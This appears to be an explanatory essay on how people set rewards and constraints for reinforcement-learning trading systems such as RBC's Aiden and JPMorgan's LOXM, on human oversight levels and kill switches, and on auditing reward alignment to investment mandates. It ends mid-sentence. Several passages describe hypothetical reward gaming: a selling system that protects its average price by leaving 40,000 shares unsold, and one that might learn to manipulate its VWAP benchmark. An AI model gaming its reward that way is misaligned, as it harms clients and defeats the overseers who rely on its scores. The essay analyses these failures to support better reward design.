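# Who sets the objective of a financial AI, and what stays in human hands once it has learned

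## Objectives, learned strategies and levels of human oversight

Banks, fund managers and brokers use automated systems to execute orders, choose portfolios, quote prices and advise clients. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn their trading rules through training, for which people supply a measure of success and a large amount of data. In both cases, someone chose the system's objective, which the client whose money it handles may never have seen.

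The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, defines AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) to include machines with "explicit or implicit objectives" and different degrees of autonomy and of adaptiveness after deployment. Bank of England figures from November 2024, reproduced in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026), class about 24% of AI uses in finance as semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% as fully autonomous.

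An objective is the quantity that a system's builders want it to maximize or minimize, such as a portfolio's return after fees or the cost of selling a block of shares. A constraint is a limit that the system may not cross, even to improve the objective, such as a cap on order size. In systems that learn by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a reward, a numerical score that follows each action. Training then produces a learned strategy, a rule nobody wrote by hand that matches situations to actions. Technical papers call this strategy a policy.

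### Learning to sell 100,000 shares

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each and learns which actions raise the total. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) illustrates it with an order to sell 100,000 shares within an hour. Selling them all at once would push the price down, but selling slowly exposes the seller to price changes in the meantime.

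At each step the system receives a state: the shares left to sell, the minutes remaining, the current price, recent volatility and so on. It picks an action, here the number of shares to sell now. A reward follows, which Halperin and colleagues write as

reward = price received − λ₁ × market impact − λ₂ × inventory risk

Market impact is how much the system's own selling moves the price, and inventory risk is the risk of holding shares it has not yet sold. A person sets λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how much each counts.

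Then comes the update. In Q-learning, perhaps the most famous method, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It corrects the estimate after every try:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

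As an invented example, suppose that 60,000 shares remain with half an hour to go, that the reward counts costs in dollars as negative numbers, and that the estimate for selling 10,000 shares now is −500. The system sells them at a cost of 150, and the best estimate from the new position is −250. With γ at 1, the reward and the new estimate add up to −400, which is 100 better than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way, to −490. If training goes well, the estimates settle after many simulated hours, and the learned strategy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state.

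A table of estimates is enough for small problems. Markets have far too many states for a table, so developers use a neural network to approximate the estimates or the strategy itself. The system's decision rule is then spread across thousands or millions of numbers, and a trader cannot work out from reading them why the system sold 10,000 shares rather than 5,000.

The objective still shapes the strategy, even though nobody tells the system how fast to sell. If a modeller raises λ₂, the objective penalises unsold shares more heavily and the system learns to sell early. If the modeller raises λ₁ instead, the system learns to spread out its sales.

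### Where people specify the system

The reward is the most obvious choice people make before training. *GIFT* (2026), a method for training portfolio systems, starts from a base reward equal to the portfolio's return over the next period minus a penalty for changes in the holdings. This formula doesn't account for risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average total reward and ignores the spread around it, as Halperin and colleagues point out, so this reward alone would favour a strategy with a slightly higher average even if it occasionally lost half the fund. A modeller can subtract a multiple of the variance of returns, though that also penalizes unusually good results. The client has the strongest claim to decide how much risk to accept, and usually does so in a mandate, a written statement of the target return, risk tolerance, costs and limits. Someone at the firm must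 then turn the mandate into a formula. In trade execution, the client may also choose the benchmark, the reference price for judging the result.

Risk can instead enter as a constraint, which, unlike a penalty in the reward, cannot be offset by enough profit. Halperin and colleagues describe systems that maximize return subject to a ceiling on drawdown, the fall from a portfolio's peak. Clients write such limits into mandates, management adds limits for the whole firm, and regulators impose some on everyone. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the possibility that regulators or trading venues could require a system's training to incorporate their rule books. Hall was unsure that this was necessary, since regulators already hold trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do.

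The list of permitted actions takes effect even earlier, because a system cannot try what is not on the list. In *GIFT*, the system may only divide money among a set of assets and cash. The fractions must be zero or more and add up to one, so the system can neither borrow nor bet on a falling price, even if doing so would increase its reward. Modellers usually draw up this list within limits set by the client and management.

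Training in a live market is impractical and costly, so execution systems learn from historical records or in a simulator. Whoever builds the simulator decides what a trade costs, how far an order moves the price and what happens to a position when borrowed money runs out. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) notes that reviews of the field keep finding simplified assumptions about execution. Training gives a system no reason to avoid a cost that the simulator leaves out. The builder may work for an outside supplier, as such suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's figures. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, argued in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of the podcast IA talks AI, that the firm still decides how to use a purchased model and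 what data it can reach.

Modellers normally choose the learning settings, but a client might well have a view on the time horizon and the discount factor, because they determine whether a loss next month counts today. A setting can also change the result without changing the objective. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained a system to trade as a broker in a simulated game. In one test they multiplied every reward by 100, which does not change the ranking of possible strategies. The payoff still fell in all five training runs, by 29 on average, in a game where the reference strategy earns 0.13.

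### Proxies, misspecification and model failure

A reward has to be a number, but what people want from a financial system often isn't one, so the modeller uses a measurable proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Hall's version for trading systems is that training optimizes whatever measure the reward contains, so a proxy that tracked the real aim at first may later diverge from it. Suppose a modeller scores the selling system on the average price of the shares it sells. A good average price usually means a good sale, but the system can also raise the average by not selling whenever the price dips. The client may then have 40,000 unsold shares at the end of the hour, even though the system scored very well.

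This is misspecification, in which the system follows its instructions but people gave it the wrong ones. Hall distinguishes it from model failure, in which the system does not do what people asked.

Model failure is unusually easy to identify in Wong and Campajola's game because mathematicians had already solved it. A broker takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information about prices, and must trade away the resulting position without paying too much. Wong and Campajola verified that the reward matched the broker's true expected payoff. The reference strategy, which they computed from the equations, earned 0.13 on average, while the two learned strategies earned −7.06 and −39.19. The network does not seem to lack capacity, since the same kind of network came close to the right actions in a simpler version of the game when the researchers supplied those actions as examples.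 A more likely cause is the component that estimates future reward, which favoured the better of two nearby actions only 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. The better learner came close to the known solution when there were no random client orders, so the failure is specific to the harder game.

More training or a better method may fix a model failure. If the objective is misspecified, the same effort makes the system better at optimising the wrong quantity, and somebody has to change the objective. Either problem could cause a losing week, and real markets have no known correct answer to compare against. Hall adds that if a tiny price change flipped a signal from "buy" to "strong sell", a person would find it extremely difficult to tell whether the change reflected an error or real but inscrutable information.

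### What people can do after training

Once a system is trading, people can monitor its orders and results, change its limits, alter its reward, retrain it, restore an earlier version or switch it off. A new limit takes effect at once if separate software checks every order before it leaves the firm, but a new reward has no effect until training resumes, because a trained strategy chooses actions based on the current state without using the reward.

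People can restore an earlier version only if somebody kept one. Because performance can deteriorate late in training, Wong and Campajola evaluated versions of their broker every 400,000 steps during training runs of four million steps and selected the one that did best on separate simulated data.

A kill switch cancels a system's orders and stops it from sending more. It does not sell the remaining 60,000 shares, so a person has to decide what to do with them. Hall still considers a kill switch necessary, along with stop limits inside the system, because no available technique fully removes the worries about predictability and adaptability.

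A frozen system, which no longer learns, keeps the strategy it had at the end of training, so the version that the firm tested is the version that trades. That strategy may become less suitable as the market changes. Wong and Campajola found that the resulting loss depended on the change, using a frozen strategy that was a mathematical formula rather than a learned one. When they halved the cost of trading, the frozen formula earned 0.296, against 0.530 for a formula recalculated at the new cost. Training a system to adjust the old formula to the lower cost recovered only 2.2% of that gap. When they instead raised the cost by half, the frozen formula did almost as well as the recalculated one (−0.162 against −0.158).

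A system that keeps learning can adapt to market changes, but its behaviour may drift from what the firm tested. Hall warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites relationships the system learned earlier. The system could then stop complying with market rules, so Hall wants managers to keep reinforcing them.

Language-model trading agents, which are large language models given trading tools and goals in ordinary words, do not fit neatly on either side, because their behaviour may change while the underlying network stays frozen. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard-setter, observed in an October 2026 report that agents' actions can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

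### IOSCO's four levels of human involvement

A firm must also decide how much people take part in individual trades. In May 2026 IOSCO published a supervisory toolkit for AI, which Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes as a set of non-binding aids for regulators. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The definitions here follow a law-firm summary on Mondaq, and the examples apply them to the sale of 100,000 shares.

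| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone; a person uses or ignores its output | The system suggests selling 10,000 shares now. The trader enters an order, or does not. |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | The system prepares the order and sends it once the trader clicks "approve". |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The system displays the order and sends it after ten seconds unless the trader blocks it. |
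| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement | The system sends every order during the hour by itself. |

If the trader leaves the desk, a human-in-the-loop system stops sending orders, while a human-on-the-loop system keeps sending all of them. High-frequency market making, which means continuously quoting prices to buy and sell, requires decisions within microseconds. Nobody can veto an order in that time, so a human-on-the-loop system would in effect be human-out-of-the-loop. One system can also operate at several levels of oversight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. With such triggers, small orders might go out freely while a large one waits for approval.

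Nathanail thought in May 2026 that finance had not quite reached the human-out-of-the-loop stage, and said that supervisors would always expect a human somewhere in the chain. It is unclear how much that human contributes. The toolkit warns of automation bias, the tendency of overseers to rely too heavily on the system they oversee. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. A trader who approves trades one at a time also can't see the reward behind each order. In the example of the system that scored well by leaving 40,000 shares unsold, each sale it proposed would have been at a good price, so a careful trader would have approved them all.

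## RBC's Aiden: the client picks a benchmark and the bank turns it into a reward

Pension funds and other large investors often hand big orders to a broker, whose algorithms split each one into many small orders. In October 2020 Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) began offering clients Aiden, an algorithm that learns to do this job by reinforcement learning. RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research centre, describes the task as buying or selling a certain number of shares for a client within a set time, at prices that lose as little as possible against a benchmark. The client picks the benchmark, and RBC turns it into a reward, making several choices that the client may never see.

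### Buying a large order

An exchange keeps a list of current offers to buy and sell, called the limit order book. In a worked example from RBC Borealis, sellers offer 500 shares at 166.00, 250 at 166.01 and more at higher prices. A buyer who wants to buy 2,250 shares at once takes everything on offer at 166.00, 166.01 and 166.02, and some of the shares at 166.03. The cheapest remaining offer is then three cents higher than before. A buyer who instead orders 1,750 shares with a limit of 166.01 gets 750 at once, while the order for the other 1,000 waits in the book and may never be filled.

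Buying more slowly reduces market impact but increases price risk, as in the earlier sale of 100,000 shares. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading*, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) draw on their work at JPMorgan to explain that the right speed depends on how much of each the client will tolerate. No trader could approve an algorithm's decisions one by one. An algorithm that reconsiders its options every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go, and each decision can include several orders at different prices.

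### What the client chooses

An Aiden client chooses the share, the direction, the quantity and the time window, and then one of two benchmarks. The volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is the average price of all trades in the share during the window, with each trade counted in proportion to its size:

VWAP = Σ (price × volume) / Σ volume

RBC at first offered only a VWAP algorithm. In November 2022 it announced a second, Aiden Arrival (RBC Capital Markets, 2022). The arrival price is the market price when the order starts.

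A client who wants to pay roughly what everybody else paid would choose VWAP. A fund manager who decided to buy because the price was 100 may care more about the arrival price, since any rise before the order is filled reduces the expected profit.

Brokers can also let clients say more about risk. Bacoyannis and colleagues list requests to limit market impact, limit exposure to price swings, or set an urgency level that balances the two. The urgency level comes closest to a direct statement of how much risk the client accepts.

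### What the bank chooses

RBC makes the remaining design choices, within the rules of regulators and exchanges. For instance, it decides what information Aiden receives. Its developers wrote formulas for several hundred quantities, called features. Some summarise the market, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between the shares people want to buy and sell. Others track Aiden's own behaviour, such as how aggressively it has traded in the last few steps and how many shares remain. The full list is a trade secret. Taylor, a former Borealis researcher, says in the slide presentation *Reinforcement Learning* that RBC kept the list out of its patent filings and that the researchers knew only part of it.

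The bank also decides what Aiden can do. At each step the network picks a level of aggressiveness, from doing nothing or withdrawing its waiting orders to buying immediately at the sellers' price. Separate software then turns that level into orders with specific prices.

Switching benchmarks can change these choices too. Hilton, an RBC executive, writes in *RBC's Aiden VWAP* (June 2024) that the VWAP algorithm has more than 200 inputs, while Aiden Arrival has more than 300, a larger set of actions and an "enhanced reward system". A client who chooses the arrival price therefore gets a different product, and any difference in results may not come from the benchmark alone.

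Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish actions that are bad because they lead to bad outcomes from actions that are bad because somebody has prohibited them. Training can discourage the first kind, but people have to add the prohibitions themselves. RBC Capital Markets and Hilton both mention that Aiden works within guardrails, but neither lists them.

*Trade Platform with Reinforcement Learning*, an RBC patent application (Burhani, Lawless and colleagues, 2019), describes a platform that could follow a schedule based on how trading volume has historically spread over the day, with a wide band on either side. The system receives a penalty during training if it falls too far behind or gets too far ahead, so the band is not a strict constraint.

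### How training works

Aiden's network has an actor and a critic. The actor assigns a probability to each level of aggressiveness, and Aiden draws one level from those probabilities. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes the chosen action more likely in similar situations if the actual reward exceeds the prediction, and less likely if it falls short. The network also passes information from each step to the next, because the order book never shows the complete state of the market.

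A few lucky prices could push the probabilities too far. RBC guards against this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that limits how much each update changes them. If the modeller sets the limit at 20%, raising a probability of 0.20 beyond 0.24 in a single update brings no further gain in training.

Training starts in a simulator that RBC built from historical trading data. The simulator runs faster than real time and lets several learning systems compete in the same market. It is less clear how much the network changes once it trades for clients. Hilton writes that Aiden learns from its performance during and after a trade. In one version of the design in the patent application, each copy of the system sends data on its experience to a master model, and the platform passes the resulting changes to the other copies within seconds. If the live system works this way,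 the network may change during the trading day and differ from the one RBC tested.

### From slippage to a reward

RBC Borealis explains Aiden's reward in general terms, as the difference between the market VWAP and the prices Aiden achieved. Burhani and colleagues give an example formula, though the live system may use another. For a buy order, it starts from the slippage so far, in units of the share's average spread, which is the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell:

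slippage = (Aiden's VWAP − market VWAP) / average spread

After each step the platform works out how much this figure has fallen. It subtracts the average improvement so far, μ, divides by the standard deviation, σ, cuts off anything beyond −1 or 1, and divides by ten:

reward = clip[(improvement − μ) / σ, −1, 1] / 10

As a hypothetical example, suppose the average spread is 0.02 and Aiden's average price falls from 100.03 to 100.02 while the market VWAP stays at 100.01. Slippage falls from 1 to 0.5, an improvement of 0.5. With μ at 0.1 and σ at 0.8, the reward is 0.05.

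If the reward for each step were simply the improvement, the rewards would add up to the improvement over the whole order, which is what the client cares about. But because of the cut-off, two orders with the same slippage can earn different rewards. For example, with μ and σ fixed over three steps, an order that beats the average improvement by one standard deviation in every step earns a total of 0.3. An order that beats it by three standard deviations in one step and matches it in the other two earns 0.1.

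The cut-off applies to bad steps as well, so a disastrous step lowers the reward no more than a moderately bad one. That probably makes training more stable, but a client who fears rare, large losses would want them to count for more.

Leaving the schedule's band brings a reward of −1, which replaces the usual reward for that step. It takes ten excellent steps to make up for one breach. Taylor lists completing the trade as a second component of Aiden's reward. Either the penalty or the completion component would help with the earlier problem of a system that protects its average price by leaving 40,000 shares unsold.

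### The same two strategies under two benchmarks

A small invented example suggests that the client's choice of benchmark can have no effect on the strategy until somebody decides how much to penalise risk, even though the benchmark looks like the client's main influence.

A client wants to buy shares whose price is 100 when the order arrives. The market VWAP will end at 101 or 99 with equal chance, and the client's order is too small to affect it. One strategy is to buy in step with market volume, which costs the VWAP plus 0.05. The other is to buy everything at once for 100.15.

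| Strategy | Price paid if VWAP is 101 | Price paid if VWAP is 99 | Cost against VWAP | Cost against arrival price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with the volume | 101.05 | 99.05 | Always 0.05 | 1.05 or −0.95; average 0.05 |
| Buy at once | 100.15 | 100.15 | −0.85 or 1.15; average 0.15 | Always 0.15 |

On average, trading with the volume is cheaper by 0.10 under both benchmarks. The gap is the same because, in each outcome, we subtract the same benchmark from the price paid under each strategy. A system that minimised only the average cost would therefore learn to trade with the volume whichever benchmark the client picked.

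The modeller can also add a penalty of λ times the variance of the cost, where the variance is 0 if the table lists "always" and 1 otherwise. Against VWAP, trading with the volume scores 0.05 and buying at once scores 0.15 + λ, so trading with the volume has the lower score for every λ. Against the arrival price, the scores are 0.05 + λ and 0.15, so buying at once has the lower score when λ exceeds 0.1. A client who asks for the arrival price could therefore get either strategy, depending on the risk penalty, which the bank may have set.

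Bacoyannis and colleagues argue for building risk into the learning rule itself. They value outcomes with a utility function U, which can give large losses extra weight, and rank actions by their certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that would be worth just as much:

CE = U⁻¹(E[U(outcome)])

E stands for the average over possible outcomes. Suppose the arrival-price client has exponential utility, a common choice, with a risk aversion of 1. Trading with the volume is then as bad for the client as a certain cost of 0.48, so buying at once for a certain 0.15 is better. With a risk aversion of 0.1, the equivalent certain cost is about 0.10, and trading with the volume is better again.

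Technical settings can change how much risk a trading AI takes without anyone intending it. Suppose a modeller stabilises training by capping each order's score at 0.50 in either direction. Against VWAP, buying at once now scores either +0.50 or −0.50, with an average of zero, while trading with the volume always scores −0.05. The cap therefore rewards a gamble more, on average, than an almost perfect match with the benchmark. RBC's example formula caps individual steps rather than whole orders, so its effect would be different and would need testing.

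### When the order moves the VWAP

The market VWAP in RBC's patent application covers all trades, including Aiden's own. This makes little difference for a small order, but a large order changes the benchmark it is measured against.

Suppose other investors trade 900,000 shares at an average of 100.00, while the client buys 100,000 at an average of 100.50. The market VWAP is then 100.05. Measured slippage is 0.45, although the client paid 0.50 more than everyone else. If the client's order makes up a fraction s of all trading,

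measured slippage = (1 − s) × (client's average price − others' average price)

If the order made up 40% of the volume, the same overpayment of 0.50 would be measured as slippage of 0.30. An order that made up all the trading would have no slippage at any price.

The order can also push up the prices other buyers pay, which raises the VWAP further. Learning from VWAP slippage therefore gives a system less incentive to avoid market impact than its client has, and in the extreme it might learn to manipulate the benchmark. The average ranking of two strategies can depend on the benchmark after all, if one moves the VWAP more than the other.

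The arrival price avoids this problem because the algorithm can't change a price from before its first trade. All of the order's impact counts as a cost, but so does every price rise the order didn't cause. It therefore takes many orders to tell a good algorithm from a lucky one.

*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026), a simulation study, gives a sense of the noise. De Witt and Pakkanen used PPO to train two systems on a reward that combined slippage against both benchmarks with penalties for leaving the schedule and for unfinished orders. They chose the weights themselves, using 0.1 for unfinished orders and 1 for everything else. Over 4,900 simulated orders, the better system's slippage against the arrival price averaged 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a percent), against 5.23 for a standard VWAP strategy. The other averaged 3.78, no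 better than the 3.77 of a baseline that varied its trading speed at random.

Each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.9, so I would not make much of the better system's lead over the random baseline. Both systems clearly beat random speeds on total cost, which also includes the cost of holding an unfinished order, at about 178 basis points against 218. They did this mainly by trading early.

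The simulated market only roughly approximates a real one. De Witt and Pakkanen's model of market impact explained about 2% to 10% of the variation in price changes, and they present their results as performance in that simulator rather than a forecast of live trading.

### JPMorgan's LOXM

JPMorgan used reinforcement learning for the same task several years before Aiden's launch. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported that the bank had tested a system called LOXM in Europe and planned to use it worldwide. LOXM learned from billions of historical and simulated trades. JPMorgan restricted the system's behaviour while it learned and kept it within the bank's general risk controls for electronic trading.

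Vaslav Glukhov, who led the research group behind LOXM, described its design at a conference covered in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn't be using single stock* (2018). LOXM chose the size, price and duration of each order, which is more direct than choosing a level of aggressiveness, as Aiden does. Glukhov added that his bank had to be able to explain the system to clients and regulators, and could not simply tell them that the machine had learned to act that way.

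Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues describe a second-generation order-placement engine that divides the work among separate learned strategies, for tasks such as placing aggressive or passive orders. Each has its own short-term reward, and a longer-term strategy learns to combine them. This makes the parts easier to understand, but modellers must choose several rewards, and the authors leave open how to combine those rewards rigorously when they conflict.

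JPMorgan's public accounts of LOXM date from 2017 and 2018, and LOXM's status in 2026 is unclear. The bank later phased out a different deep-learning model, launched for currency trading in 2019. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients.

### What Aiden's clients can see and check

RBC addresses the same problem with Aiden Insights. Basar (2021), in *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform*, reported plans for a portal where clients could see explanations of Aiden's actions in real time. Three years later, Hilton described a more modest explanation system, an "initial version" that RBC's own coverage team uses to tell clients how Aiden is adapting and making decisions.

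Neither account mentions showing clients the reward formula. A client might hear that Aiden sped up because prices had become volatile but still not know how heavily the bank penalises variability, or whether Aiden would have waited under a different penalty.

Aiden remains in use. It had reached UK and European clients by June 2024, and in January 2026 RBC still presented it as a trading platform that uses deep reinforcement learning. The name now also covers other software, so some figures for Aiden are misleading. NVIDIA's *RBC Capital Markets Advances Research and Banking Capabilities With Agentic AI*, a supplier's account, reports more than 8,000 Aiden users across the bank, but these are users of language-model tools for research and banking staff.

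The claims about how well these systems trade come only from the banks. RBC's launch announcement, carried by Markets Media, said Aiden maintained its performance through the market turmoil of COVID-19, though RBC was still testing the platform during the worst of it, in March 2020. The bank's figure of 32 million calculations per order measures computing effort, not the quality of the prices. According to Pulse Nigeria, JPMorgan said LOXM far outperformed existing methods, a claim that also rests on the bank's own trials.

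A large client could test Aiden by randomly assigning similar orders to it and to an ordinary algorithm with the same benchmark. The client should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because two systems with the same average slippage may have very different risk penalties.

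## From a written investment mandate to a reward: a 2026 audit method

A client who compares two algorithms' results, as a large client of Aiden could, learns how well they traded but not whether either has the right objective. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that researchers often take a well-defined reward for granted, although rewards are hard to design and equally hard to check. The audit method in *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, October 2026) does this checking for one kind of investment mandate. It starts from a mandate that somebody has already written as a formula and measures how far a system's decisions depart from it.

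### Variance and squared gains

The formula is a mean-variance preference, which trades return against risk:

value = expected return − φ × variance of return

The variance is the average squared distance of the return from its average, and φ is the client's risk aversion. The formula ignores everything about the return except its average and variance. Kolm and Ritter point out in *Modern Perspectives on Reinforcement Learning in Finance* that, for a large class of return distributions, including many with frequent extreme returns, it still leads to the same choices as maximising the expected utility of final wealth.

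If an asset is equally likely to return 20% more than cash or the same as cash, its mean excess return is 10% and its standard deviation is 10%, so its variance is 0.01. For a client with a risk aversion of 5, putting a fraction u of the money into the asset has a value of 0.1u − 0.05u². This value is highest at u = 1.0, when all the money is in the asset, and the client values that investment as much as a certain gain of 5%.

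It is awkward to put variance into a reward, because variance depends on the average gain, which in turn depends on the strategy that the system has yet to learn. Ritter (2017), in *Machine Learning for Trading*, suggested starting with the average set to zero, which gives the common shortcut:

reward = gain − φ × gain²

The average squared gain equals the variance plus the square of the average gain, so this reward penalises the expected return as well as the risk. An asset that always returned exactly 10% would have no variance, but the shortcut would still subtract half its return. In the example, the average squared return is 0.02 rather than 0.01, so the system learns to hold 0.5. That holding maximises the reward, but the client values it at 3.75% instead of 5%.

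Ritter expected the error to be small unless the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, was very high. With a single asset and no costs, the shortcut produces a holding equal to the right one divided by one plus the square of this ratio. The ratio here is 1 per period, which is extreme. With a ratio of 1 per year and monthly trading, the monthly ratio would be about 0.29, and the holding would be only 8% too small.

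The modeller can correct the error by lowering the penalty, which Tavakoli and colleagues call reward calibration. If a is the expected gain, before costs, of the right portfolio, then

A = 1 + 2φa, and the new penalty is φ / A

With a at 0.10, A is 2 and the penalty falls from 5 to 2.5, which restores the holding of 1.0.

The calibration formula depends on the right portfolio, which a modeller does not know before training. The formula comes from Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They guess *a*, train the system, measure its expected gain and use that as the next guess. They proved that no round makes the risk-adjusted objective worse. In the example, starting from a guess of zero gives holdings of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1.0.

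### Correcting the risk but not the cost

Suppose the client starts with cash and pays a 2% cost on whatever the system buys. The right holding falls to 0.8. The expected gain before costs is 0.08, so A is 1.8 and the calibrated penalty is about 2.78. A modeller who changes the penalty but leaves the cost at 2% gets a holding of 0.72.

This happens because the calibrated reward is the client's objective divided by A, apart from a constant and a term that is zero at the right portfolio. Every part of the objective therefore has to be divided by the same number. Dividing the cost by 1.8 as well, to 1.11%, brings the holding back to 0.8.

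| What the system maximises | Risk penalty | Cost in the formula | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, no cost | 5 × variance | None | 1.0 |
| Shortcut, no cost | 5 × squared gain | None | 0.5 |
| Calibrated shortcut, no cost | 2.5 × squared gain | None | 1.0 |
| Mandate with cost | 5 × variance | 2% | 0.8 |
| Risk corrected, cost unchanged | 2.78 × squared gain | 2% | 0.72 |
| Risk and cost corrected | 2.78 × squared gain | 1.11% | 0.8 |

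By coincidence, a penalty of 2.5 with the full 2% cost also gives 0.8. With a single asset, the average squared gain is always twice the variance here, so halving the penalty works at any cost. With several assets, the average squared gain is no longer proportional to the variance, and the simple correction can fail once there are costs or a ban on borrowing. When Tavakoli and colleagues applied the correction to portfolios of 30 and 49 industries, it worsened the match with the mandate in all 14 cases.

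### Why several periods add another error

Adding up one-period risk penalties gives the risk of the final result only if gains in different periods are independent, as Ritter assumed. Suppose instead that the system expects to gain 11% from later trading if the asset returns 20% now, and 9% if it returns 0%. Higher returns now then come with higher expected gains later, so final wealth varies more than the one-period variance implies.

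The extra risk depends on the covariance between today's return and the expected later gain, which is 0.001 here. This risk reduces the client's value by 2 × 5 × 0.001 × u, or 0.01u, so the right holding without costs falls from 1.0 to 0.9. A one-period reward still leads to 1.0, however carefully the modeller calibrates it. If expected later gains were instead higher after a poor return, the right holding would be above 1.0.

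A per-step penalty can also penalise a strategy that has no risk, as *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) describes. A strategy that is certain to gain 1% in January and 3% in February has no risk, but a penalty on the variance of its monthly gains makes it look risky because the two gains differ. Zhang and colleagues accept this imperfect proxy because the variance of the total is much harder to optimise, and the per-step variance sets an upper limit on it.

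Tavakoli and colleagues prove that if each step's gain includes interest on the client's wealth, no constant penalty makes the squared-gain reward match the mandate exactly over two or more periods. The reward makes the best holding depend on the client's current wealth, but their reading of the mandate does not.

### Committing to a plan or deciding again

That reading is a choice, because a mandate with a mean-variance preference can leave open whether the manager should judge risk and return once, at the start, or again at each date. When the objective includes variance, the plan that looked best at the start may no longer look best halfway through.

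*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) contrasts an investor who makes a plan and sticks to it with one who knows she will decide again later and plans for that now. The formulas in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) show how much the two can differ. Suppose the client invests in the 20%-or-0% asset for two periods, with independent returns and no interest or costs. Holdings are now fractions of the starting wealth, and the client can borrow.

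The committed investor holds 2.0 in the first period. After a gain she sells everything, and after no gain she holds 2.0 again. The investor who decides again at each date holds 1.0 in both periods. At the start, the committed plan is worth 0.15 to the client and the other strategy 0.10. But if the first period brings no gain, a client who applies the same formula to the remaining period will value the planned holding of 2.0 at zero and a holding of 1.0 at 0.05, and would then want to abandon the plan.

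He and Zhou also describe a naive investor, who makes a new long-term plan at every date without expecting to change it. She would hold 2.0 and then 1.0, which is worth only 0.05 when judged from the start. A firm that regularly retrains its system for the remaining horizon could do the same by accident.

He and Zhou see no uniform criterion for ranking the three types, so somebody has to choose one. A client whose money is locked up until a fixed date might prefer commitment, while one who reviews the fund every quarter might want the manager to decide again each time. If nobody asks the client, the modeller decides by picking a training method, which in this example doubles or halves the initial holding.

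Neither reading is always more cautious. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares investors who commit to a plan with those who decide again later, and finds that the second group tends to take less risk over long horizons. With a risk measure based on large losses instead of variance, that group takes noticeably more risk over short horizons.

Tavakoli and colleagues chose the reading in which the investor decides again at each date, which technical papers call an equilibrium. A system that followed the committed plan would therefore look wrong by their standard, even if its client had asked for that plan.

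### Three sources of error

For each date and market state, the audit calculates how much the client's value would rise if the system changed only its current action and kept its learned strategy afterwards. Tavakoli and colleagues call this the one-step deviation gain. In the first example, a system that holds 0.5 instead of 1.0 has a deviation gain of 0.0125, the difference between 0.05 and 0.0375.

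They prove an upper limit on this gain that does not require anyone to know the right strategy:

√(deviation gain) ≤ learning error + reward error + error in valuing the future

The first term, the learning error, is the size of the slope of the system's own reward as the holding changes. If a slightly different holding would still raise that reward, training stopped too early. The second term, the reward error, comes from the difference between that slope and the slope of the client's objective, as estimated with the system's own forecasts of later gains. The third term measures the critic's errors in those forecasts. Only errors that differ between market states matter. A critic whose forecasts are 5% too high everywhere does no harm, because the mistake doesn't favour any action.

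Suppose one system has learned the shortcut reward perfectly and holds 0.5. A second has the correct reward but also holds 0.5 because its training ended early. The client loses 0.0125 either way. The loss comes entirely from reward error, or misspecification, in the first system and entirely from learning error in the second.

A third system has the correct multi-period reward, but its critic predicts a later gain of 10% regardless of the asset's current return. The system holds 1.0 instead of the correct 0.9, and the client loses 0.0005. If the modeller had used a one-period reward instead, the holding and the loss would be the same, but the audit would attribute them to reward error.

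Errors in valuing the future are easy to miss. Tavakoli and colleagues constructed a system whose own estimates showed no room for improvement, although the true deviation gain was 0.103. The audit's upper limit was 0.897, almost nine times the true gain, so it would have detected the problem but overstated its size.

Their training method includes the missing future term by drawing two possible outcomes from the same starting point:

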